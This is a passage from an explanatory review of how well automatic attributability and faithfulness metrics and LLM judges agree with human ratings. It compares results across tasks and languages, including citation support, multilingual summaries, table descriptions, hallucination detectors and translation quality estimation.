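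Many pages were too long for the metrics, so the team cut them into pieces of up to 150 words. They tested whether the scores correlated with the three levels, separated each pair of levels, and ranked the supporting pieces first in a pool of candidates. AutoAIS, the NLI model that *SEAHORSE* used for comparison, had the highest correlation (Pearson 0.64) and the best average AUC. BERTScore and another similarity metric beat it in the ranking test, perhaps because irrelevant text causes more errors in entailment models than in similarity metrics.

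| Metric | Full or none | Full or partial | Partial or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| AlignScore | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| FactCC | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

All the metrics do worse when one of the levels is partial support. AIS raters reject partly supported sentences just as they reject unsupported ones, so the last column matters little for attributability. A perfect metric of attributability would give both kinds of sentence the same low score and get 0.50 in that column. AutoAIS gave a sentence with one supported claim and one unsupported claim a score of 0.0004, a low score that the AIS rule would justify.

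The first two columns are the relevant ones. If the levels occur in the proportions given above, AutoAIS has an AUC of about 0.90 for separating fully supported sentences from the rest. It is still clearly worse at rejecting partly right sentences, which readers are also most likely to miss.

GPT-3.5's scores were close to guessing, but later models do much better. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with trained human judges. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system finds passages and then writes an answer from them. The team had 45 sets of answers from competing systems, and GPT-4o's prompt suggested the "according to" test. GPT-4o and the human judges chose the same level, out of three, for 56% of the 6,742 pairs that people judged without seeing GPT-4o's label. The kappa calculated from the published totals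 is about 0.33.

The AIS rule distinguishes only between full support and anything less. The same totals imply that GPT-4o and the human judges agreed on this distinction in 74% of cases, with a kappa of 0.47. Two *SEAHORSE* raters agreed about as well with each other. GPT-4o was more lenient than the human judges at the lowest level, finding no support in 18% of cases, compared with their 35%.

Agreement on whole systems was much higher. Kendall's tau between the human and GPT-4o rankings of the systems was above 0.79, so the two rankings had about nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order.

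Thakur and colleagues also asked another person to re-judge 537 of the disputed pairs. Among the pairs that the original judges had labelled without help, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31%. Some of the original judges had overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage. This is evidence that the human labels contain errors, but the new judge may have been more lenient, since they found full support in half of the disputed pairs.

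For another 14 topics, the human judges saw GPT-4o's label before deciding, and exact agreement rose to 72%. Part of that rise probably comes from judges accepting the label they were shown, so that part shouldn't count as better performance by GPT-4o.

### Choosing a metric for retrieved answers in 2026

The TREC competition still compares human assessors with model judges. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that human assessors and the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B both rated the support for each sentence in 2025, again using only the first citation.

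Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested whether any of eight inexpensive metrics works for all generated answers. They used four datasets from the AttributionBench collection, with 1,610 human labels in total, and a separate dataset, HAGRID. All five are labelled for whether the cited evidence supports a sentence. The table gives AUCs for four of the metrics.

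| Dataset | NLI model trained on MNLI | BERTScore | MiniCheck | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The NLI model is the best of the eight on AttributedQA but close to guessing on LFQA, although raters were asked the same question for both. Long evidence may be the cause, since LFQA's passages run to about 320 words. The model is best again on HAGRID, which has long answers but short quotations as evidence, so answer length can't be the whole explanation. Truncation probably isn't the cause either, because doubling the model's input limit made no difference. Not all NLI models fail on LFQA, since another one, trained on FEVER, scored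 0.72.

Ding and colleagues tested whether average performance on existing datasets is a good guide to choosing a metric for new data. They left out one AttributionBench dataset at a time and chose the metric with the best average on the other three. They then calculated the *regret*, the AUC of the best metric on the omitted dataset minus that of the chosen one. When they left out AttributedQA, they chose BERTScore, which had an AUC of 0.69 on that dataset, compared with 0.90 for the best metric, a regret of 0.21. The average regret was 0.17. Always using MiniCheck would have reduced it to 0.04, but identifying MiniCheck as the safest choice requires results from all four datasets.

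A prompted judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was steadier, with AUCs between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four datasets, but it cost about 100 times as much. It also gave no usable score for 15% of the sampled items, which could have affected the result. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 also labelled 160 items. The kappa between their labels was 0.83, but only about 0.47 between theirs and people's. They matched the human labels for about 90% of the AttributedQA items and about 60% of the ExpertQA items. This strengthens the suspicion from LLM-AggreFact that ExpertQA's labels are part of the problem.

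Two small studies from late 2026 point to similar limits. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tests a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. People and a GPT-5.4 judge scored how well its answers were grounded in the retrieved text, from 0 to 2. Their averages were almost identical (1.63 and 1.67), but the weighted kappa on individual answers was only 0.40. In *InsightRAG* (2026), which is about writing scientific surveys, an automatic judge agreed with people on 20 of 24 citations and was more lenient on the other four.

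### References compared with no references on eight datasets

When a metric agrees less with human judgements on a new task, developers might consider returning to written references. *Is Reference Necessary in the Evaluation of NLG Systems?* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared three reference-free metrics with five reference-based ones on eight datasets of summaries, data-to-text outputs and dialogue. Four of the datasets have ratings of consistency with the source, and one of them, QAGS, has separate results for CNN and XSum articles. The table shows Spearman correlations with those ratings for two of the reference-free metrics and for the best reference-based metric on each dataset.

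| Dataset | Task | UniEval | BARTScore | Best with references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-CNN | summaries | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| QAGS-XSum | summaries | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| SummEval | summaries | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| SFHOT | data-to-text | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| SFRES | data-to-text | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

BARTScore measures the probability a language model assigns to the output given the source. On summaries, both reference-free metrics beat every metric that uses references, but on data-to-text the advantage is small or absent. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the underlying models handle structured input poorly because they were trained mostly on prose. That would fit FactKB's poor performance on TaTA.

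In dialogue, only UniEval did as well as the reference-based metrics, and BARTScore's correlations were close to zero. The results show that a metric can fail on conversations, where many different replies are acceptable, but the ratings cover coherence and fluency, so they don't directly measure attributability.

On SummEval, the reference-free metrics also agreed less with raters on the outputs of better systems. Sheng and colleagues conclude that such metrics may be unreliable for high-quality text. Part of the drop is expected, though, because the ratings of a good system vary less.

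They advise rating 50 outputs before using a metric on a new task, and treating a Spearman correlation above 0.3 as moderate agreement. Checking first is sensible, but 50 outputs are enough to detect only a gross failure. If the sample correlation is 0.30, the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.53. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side would take about 320 outputs.

### Agreement on the home task and the new one

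The table compares results for several metrics. Even the AUCs are only roughly comparable, because the texts differ in difficulty and the labels differ in quality.

| Metric | Home task | Agreement | New task | Agreement | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactKB | news summaries (FRANK) | Pearson 0.43–0.47 | English table descriptions (TaTA) | Pearson 0.22 | No: the first is a partial correlation |
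| UniEval | summaries | Spearman 0.39–0.62 | data-to-text | Spearman 0.20–0.21 | No: the spread of ratings may differ |
| MiniCheck | claims and documents (LLM-AggreFact) | balanced accuracy 74.7% | cited answers (AttributionBench) | AUC 0.58–0.88 | No: different statistics |
| FactCC | news summaries (*TRUE*) | AUC 0.59–0.76 | dialogue (*TRUE*) | AUC 0.55–0.64 | Roughly |
| Q² | dialogue (*TRUE*) | AUC 0.80–0.86 | summaries (*TRUE*) | AUC 0.69–0.88 | Roughly |
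| *SEAHORSE* metric | its own summaries | AUC 0.85 | dialogue (*TRUE*) | AUC 0.82–0.87 | Roughly: the home labels are noisier |
| AutoAIS | FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS | AUC 0.95–0.99 | citations, full or partial support | AUC 0.82 | Roughly: it trained on the home datasets |

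## Whether agreement survives a change of language

Most of the evidence so far comes from English texts. Other languages can cause a metric trouble in three different situations.

In the first case, the source and output share a language other than English, as when a system describes a Hausa table in Hausa. The metric has to process Hausa, but it can still rely partly on words that appear in both texts.

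In the second case, the source and output are in different languages, as in a translation or an English summary of a Hausa report, so they share few words. Suppose the home and land table were in Russian and the test sentences in English. Only "18" in S1 would match the table, so the precision part of its Table F1 would fall from 8/9 to 1/9. S3, which swaps the percentages, would score higher, at 2/9, because it contains two matching numbers.

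In the third, the metric has had no training in the language, though this is a matter of degree. The *SEAHORSE* metric started from mT5, which was trained on text in 101 languages, and was then trained on rated summaries in six. Hausa is only in the first group, and Fongbe, a language of Benin, is in neither.

FactKB is unsuitable for all three, because its base model, RoBERTa, learned from English text.

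### Summaries in 45 languages

mFACE, a 2023 dataset, has the broadest human ratings, covering 31,500 summaries of BBC articles in 45 languages. Its raters used the AIS definition of attribution. *SEAHORSE* reports how well several metrics predict these ratings, both across all 45 languages and across the five that mFACE shares with the SEAHORSE dataset (English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese).

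| Metric | Five shared languages: Pearson / AUC | All 45 languages: Pearson / AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE against the article | 0.14 / 0.58 | 0.09 / 0.52 |
| NLI model trained on XNLI | 0.45 / 0.82 | 0.34 / 0.74 |
| *SEAHORSE* metric | 0.50 / 0.79 | 0.52 / 0.81 |
| Metric trained on mFACE | 0.51 / 0.81 | 0.52 / 0.82 |

The last three all start from mT5-XXL, so they can process the same languages but differ in their later training. XNLI is a set of entailment examples in 15 languages, including the five shared ones. Across all 45 languages, the NLI model agrees with raters clearly less well than before, while the *SEAHORSE* metric does about as well. It also nearly matches the metric trained on mFACE, whose ratings cover all 45. The *SEAHORSE* metric was trained on far more ratings, which may have made up for covering fewer languages.

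This is good evidence that a metric can work in languages for which it was not trained on any ratings. However, only the language was new to the *SEAHORSE* metric, which had already been trained on ratings of BBC summaries, some from the same collection as mFACE's. The NLI model, by contrast, had not been trained on summaries.

On the five shared languages, the NLI model has the higher AUC but the lower correlation. The spread of the scores could explain this. Differences in failure rates cannot, because both metrics scored the same summaries. If a model gives a good summary 0.02 and a bad one 0.01, the pair counts fully towards its AUC but adds almost nothing to its correlation. The *SEAHORSE* metric was trained to predict ratings, so the size of its scores probably matches them more closely. For these five languages, the NLI model could still be the better filter if a developer tuned its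 cut-off.

### What an average over languages can hide

A metric can have an average AUC of 0.81 over 45 languages and still fail in several of them. For example, an AUC of 0.85 in 40 languages and 0.50 in the other five would give the same average. A developer who needs a metric for one language therefore needs the AUC for that language.

Pooling texts from several languages also mixes two problems. The metric may be poor at telling attributable outputs from unattributable ones within a language, or it may give generally higher scores in some languages than in others. Suppose half the outputs in each of two languages are attributable, and a metric has an AUC of 0.90 in each language, but all its scores in the second are 1.5 standard deviations lower. Under the normal model used earlier, the AUC over the pooled outputs is only 0.84, because many attributable outputs in the second language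 score below unattributable ones in the first.

This could explain some of the NLI model's drop from 0.82 to 0.74. If so, the pooled figure understates how well the model does within each language. Pooling can also overstate a metric's performance if the metric gives higher scores in the languages where more summaries are good.

Differences in score level between languages matter a great deal when a metric is used with a pass mark. In the example, a pass mark halfway between the average scores for good and bad outputs in the first language rejects 18% of the good outputs in that language and 72% of those in the second. A pass mark tuned on English can therefore work badly in another language, even if the metric ranks outputs equally well in both.

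### The best language to train on, according to STATA

TaTA contains the same tables in eight languages, so Gehrmann and colleagues could test how well a system trained in one language writes in another. They trained a separate mT5-XXL model on each language, had every model describe the test tables in all eight, and scored the results with STATA.

The model trained on Swahili had the highest scores in almost every combination. English was far from the best training language, although mT5's pretraining data contained much more English than Swahili. Gehrmann and colleagues suggest that Swahili does well because it shares vocabulary with English, Arabic and Portuguese and is distantly related to Igbo and Yorùbá. But it also transferred well to Hausa, which is not a close relative. On an average of the older metrics, however, Hausa and Yorùbá were the strongest languages.

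No raters judged these outputs, so the case for Swahili rests on STATA's much higher correlation with ratings of other outputs. That correlation pools all eight languages, so STATA might be less accurate in some of them, though whether this matters depends on the kind of error.

Training languages can be compared even if STATA inflates scores more in some languages than in others, because the comparison is between models writing in the same target language. If STATA scores everything in Hausa 0.1 too high, all eight models' scores rise equally and their ranking doesn't change.

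Unequal sensitivity can change the order of the averages. Suppose two models produce these shares of acceptable sentences:

| | First target language | Second target language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Model B | 30% | 45% | 37.5% |

If STATA's scores in the first language are only half as high as they should be, model A gets 30% in the first language and 20% in the second, while model B gets 15% and 45%. Model B now leads on average, by 30% to 25%. The lead can change only because each model is better in one of the languages. A model that leads in every target language keeps its lead however much weight each language gets. Since Swahili led almost everywhere, the finding is fairly safe from this problem too.

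The finding does require STATA to rank the models correctly within each target language. One reason to doubt that it can is that a model trained only on Swahili might make mistakes that are missing from STATA's training data, such as writing Swahili words in a Hausa sentence.

Second, mT5 splits text into many more tokens in some languages than in others. The input for an average TaTA training table is 369 tokens long in English, 662 in Yorùbá and 952 in Arabic. STATA reads at most 2,048 tokens, so a large table that fits in English can lose cells in Arabic. A correct sentence about the missing cells would then look unsupported.

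Comparing target languages is riskier still. To conclude that systems write better Hausa than Yorùbá, for example, the scores must be equally lenient in both languages, and even the human ratings are unreliable for this. Raters marked every Yorùbá example as requiring reasoning, which Gehrmann and colleagues attribute to different readings of the instructions. They advise comparing systems within one language. A metric trained on these ratings can learn the habits of each language's raters as well as the rating rules.

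TaTA also has a Russian test set, but Gehrmann and colleagues had no Russian ratings to train STATA on, so they reported only chrF, which they called noisy. The four versions of mT5-XXL trained on all the languages had chrF scores from 0.23 to 0.34 in Russian, although their scores were within 0.02 of one another in the eight main languages.

STATA could have scored Russian text, since mT5 covers Russian, but nobody would have known how accurate the scores were. The mFACE results give some reason to expect that STATA would have worked, but they come from a metric with many more ratings and from news summaries, which seldom require arithmetic. Having people rate a few hundred Russian sentences would test this directly.

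### Judges in ten languages

Large language models are trained on text in many languages, so a prompted judge doesn't need ratings in each language. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) compares the decision model Jev with two general language models. One of its tests uses METAL, a dataset of summaries in ten languages. Each judge decided whether everything in a summary was stated or implied in its article, and its decisions were scored against the majority verdict of three annotators. The table gives balanced accuracy, with Jev's AUC in the last column.

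| Language | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-6.1 | Jev's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.6% | 75.2% | 76.9% | 0.92 |
| French | 90.8% | 87.0% | 81.0% | 0.97 |
| Chinese | 89.3% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 0.98 |
| Hindi | 77.7% | 74.8% | 71.7% | 0.88 |
| Arabic | 84.6% | 84.4% | 78.6% | 0.92 |
| Bengali | 79.1% | 77.5% | 72.5% | 0.76 |
| Russian | 89.4% | 88.9% | 75.3% | 0.94 |
| Turkish | 89.8% | 85.9% | 79.7% | 0.96 |
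| Japanese | 90.7% | 94.4% | 84.0% | 0.98 |
| Swahili | 87.4% | 90.2% | 81.2% | 0.95 |

All three judges did better in Swahili than in English, so performance does not simply decline as languages become less common online. Jev's AUC averages 0.93 over the ten languages but is only 0.76 in Bengali, where Qwen's is 0.71.

These differences are uncertain because each language has only about 97 summaries. If 20 of them were unfaithful, a balanced accuracy of 80% would have a margin of about 10 points either way. Summary and label quality may also vary between languages.

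Results on MEMERAG, another dataset in the study, suggest that such differences between datasets matter. MEMERAG contains 2,034 labelled sentences in five languages, taken from answers based on retrieved passages. Hindi was the weakest language for all three judges on METAL, but the strongest for Jev (71.9%) and GPT-6.1 (75.1%) on MEMERAG. If these judges were simply weak in Hindi, they should have done poorly on both datasets. The MEMERAG label also requires a sentence to be relevant to the question, so it doesn't measure attributability alone.

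### False acceptances on exam questions

The clearest evidence that judges have trouble in less common languages comes from a test that gives them no source text. Liu and colleagues took 311 multiple-choice exam questions in 23 languages and gave the judges one right and one wrong answer to each, as labelled by the answer key. Because the questions are the same in every language, this test avoids the differences in content that complicate METAL.

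Jev correctly judged 93.6% of the English answers but only 83.1% of the Swahili and 74.9% of the Yorùbá ones. Most of the new errors were false acceptances. In the seven languages with the least training text, 8.25% of all answers were wrong ones that Jev had rejected in English but now accepted. Half of the answers were wrong, so this is about one wrong answer in six, compared with about one in fifty for GPT-6.1. Qwen mostly made the opposite error, rejecting right answers.

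This rate of false acceptances comes from exam answers and shouldn't be applied to summaries. Judging an exam answer requires understanding the question and knowing the subject, whereas a summary can be checked against the article, which is in the same language and often uses similar words. Jev's good result on Swahili summaries fits this explanation. Jev did worst on the exam questions in Yorùbá, but METAL doesn't include that language, so Jev's accuracy on Yorùbá summaries is unknown.

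The study also tested whether the judge's instructions should be written in the language of the text. Translating the instructions from English changed Jev's balanced accuracy on the exam questions from 89.4% to 89.2%, which is within the margin of error. English instructions are therefore a reasonable default, at least for Jev.

### Detectors and the models they check

Language models make more mistakes in languages with little training text. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors of these mistakes get worse at the same rate, using factual and exam questions in up to five languages.

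The study's most accurate detectors were small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it starts to answer. On questions about capitals, the four models' average accuracy fell from 77% in English to about 26% in Urdu. The AUC of one such classifier, trained separately for each language, fell only from 0.79 to about 0.70.

The contrast is real but smaller than these figures suggest. The detector lost about 30% of its advantage over guessing, while the models lost 66% of their accuracy. Some of the detector's loss may also come from less accurate labels in the other languages. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. A manual check found this rule right in more than 95% of English cases but only just over 88% of cases in the other languages.

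Training data in the right language made a large difference. The table gives average AUCs on the capitals questions for a second version of the detector, which uses the models' attention scores. The last column is calculated from the published percentage drops.

| Language tested | Trained on the same language | Trained on all five languages | Trained on English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
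| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Bengali | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Urdu | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The detector that Datta and colleagues trained only on English performs close to chance in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The *SEAHORSE* metric still performed well in languages for which it had no training ratings. This could be because it was trained on six languages rather than one, or because it compares two texts instead of using another model's internal activity. Datta and colleagues did not study attributability, since their models answered from memory without a source, and no raters judged the answers in the main tests.

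### Classifiers trained on synthetic errors

In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) check answers against a source. They started from questions about Wikipedia articles, with answers that appear word for word in the text. GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer with false facts, dates or numbers and marked the altered parts. Because this needs no human labels, they could produce data in 215 languages. They then trained classifiers for 30 European languages to label each token (a word or part of a word) as supported or unsupported.

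The classifiers labelled about 90% of tokens correctly in both Danish and German, the two languages for which accuracy is reported. But GPT-5-mini produced the errors in both the training and test data, so a classifier could do well by recognising the kinds of changes that model makes. Real systems may make different errors.

Thoresen and Smart used the classifiers to estimate how often five language models give unsupported answers. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the classifiers flagged at least one token in 7% of answers in English, 17% in German, 52% in Danish and 60% in Icelandic. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the figures were 3%, 6%, 8% and 19%.

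The models may well be less faithful in Icelandic, but the classifier could also be less accurate in it. Thoresen and Smart warn that false alarms may inflate the rates for less common languages, and that these languages tend to need more tokens for the same content. More tokens give the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 1% of supported tokens, independently of one another, it will flag about 10% of fully supported ten-token answers and 18% of fully supported twenty-token ones. Human labels for a few hundred Icelandic answers would show how much of the 19% is false alarms.

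### Translation as the cross-language case

Translation research offers the most evidence on cases where the source and output are in different languages. CometKiwi and MetricX-QE are models trained on human ratings to score a translation against its source, without a reference translation. They measure translation quality, which isn't the same as attributability. A translation that leaves out half a sentence is bad, but the half it keeps may be fully attributable to the source.

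Reference-free translation metrics often give competing systems similar scores. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for nine English-to-Korean translation systems. Average scores ranged from 0.806 to 0.861 on CometKiwi and from 3.60 to 4.44 on MetricX-QE, where lower is better. Professional translators who saw whole documents gave the same systems between 78 and 92 points out of 100.

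A metric whose scores span a narrow range can still be informative. Significance tests on the CometKiwi scores sorted the nine systems into five groups. The larger problem is that the metrics ranked the systems differently from the translators. The published averages give a Kendall's tau with the translators' ranking of 0.22 for CometKiwi and 0.28 for MetricX-QE, though nine systems are too few for a precise estimate. The system with the highest CometKiwi score came fourth with the translators.

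Comparing or averaging scores across languages turns small gaps between systems into a serious problem. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested whether equally good translations get equal scores in nine target languages. GPT-4o inserted serious errors into correct translations of the same English sentences, and native speakers removed unsuitable examples. The team then combined these errors to make translations containing one to five of them. Translations with the same number of errors should have similar scores in every language.

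They did not. The table gives the standard deviation of the average scores across the nine languages, as a percentage of their mean.

| Metric | One error | Five errors |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-22 | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| CometKiwi-23 | 6.1% | 18.9% |
| MetricX-23-QE | 23.6% | 15.4% |

These percentages depend on where each metric's scale starts, so they don't allow a fair comparison between metrics, but they can be compared with the spread between systems on the same kind of scale. The nine English–Korean systems had a standard deviation of about 2% of their mean CometKiwi score. The spread between languages for CometKiwi-23, with one error per sentence, was three times as large. This ratio is rough because the two studies used different texts and may have used different sizes of the model. Still, it suggests that a difference in average score between two languages may reflect the metric's scale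 more than the quality of the translations.

One remedy is to put each language on a common scale:

adjusted score = (score − average for that language) / standard deviation for that language

*XQ-MEval* calculates the average and standard deviation from its artificial translations, which are designed to have the same quality in every language. Calculating them from the outputs of the systems under test would remove any real difference in quality between languages.

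The adjustment helped only a little. For single translations pooled over the nine languages, CometKiwi-23's tau with the known number of errors rose from 0.38 to 0.40, and MetricX-23-QE's from 0.32 to 0.34. Most of the disagreement must therefore have other causes, such as the metrics penalising some errors more than others of equal weight. The errors are artificial, and a serious error in one language may not do exactly as much damage as a serious error in another.

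None of the nine target languages is African, and Kim, Zouhar and colleagues studied only Korean, so neither study shows how well these metrics score translations into Hausa or Fongbe. For Hausa, TaTA has several hundred human ratings of table descriptions, which a developer could use to check a metric when source and output are both in Hausa. For Fongbe, none of the datasets described here has any ratings, and models built on mT5 were not pretrained on the language. A metric would still score a Fongbe text, but there is no evidence that the score would agree with a Fongbe speaker's judgement.
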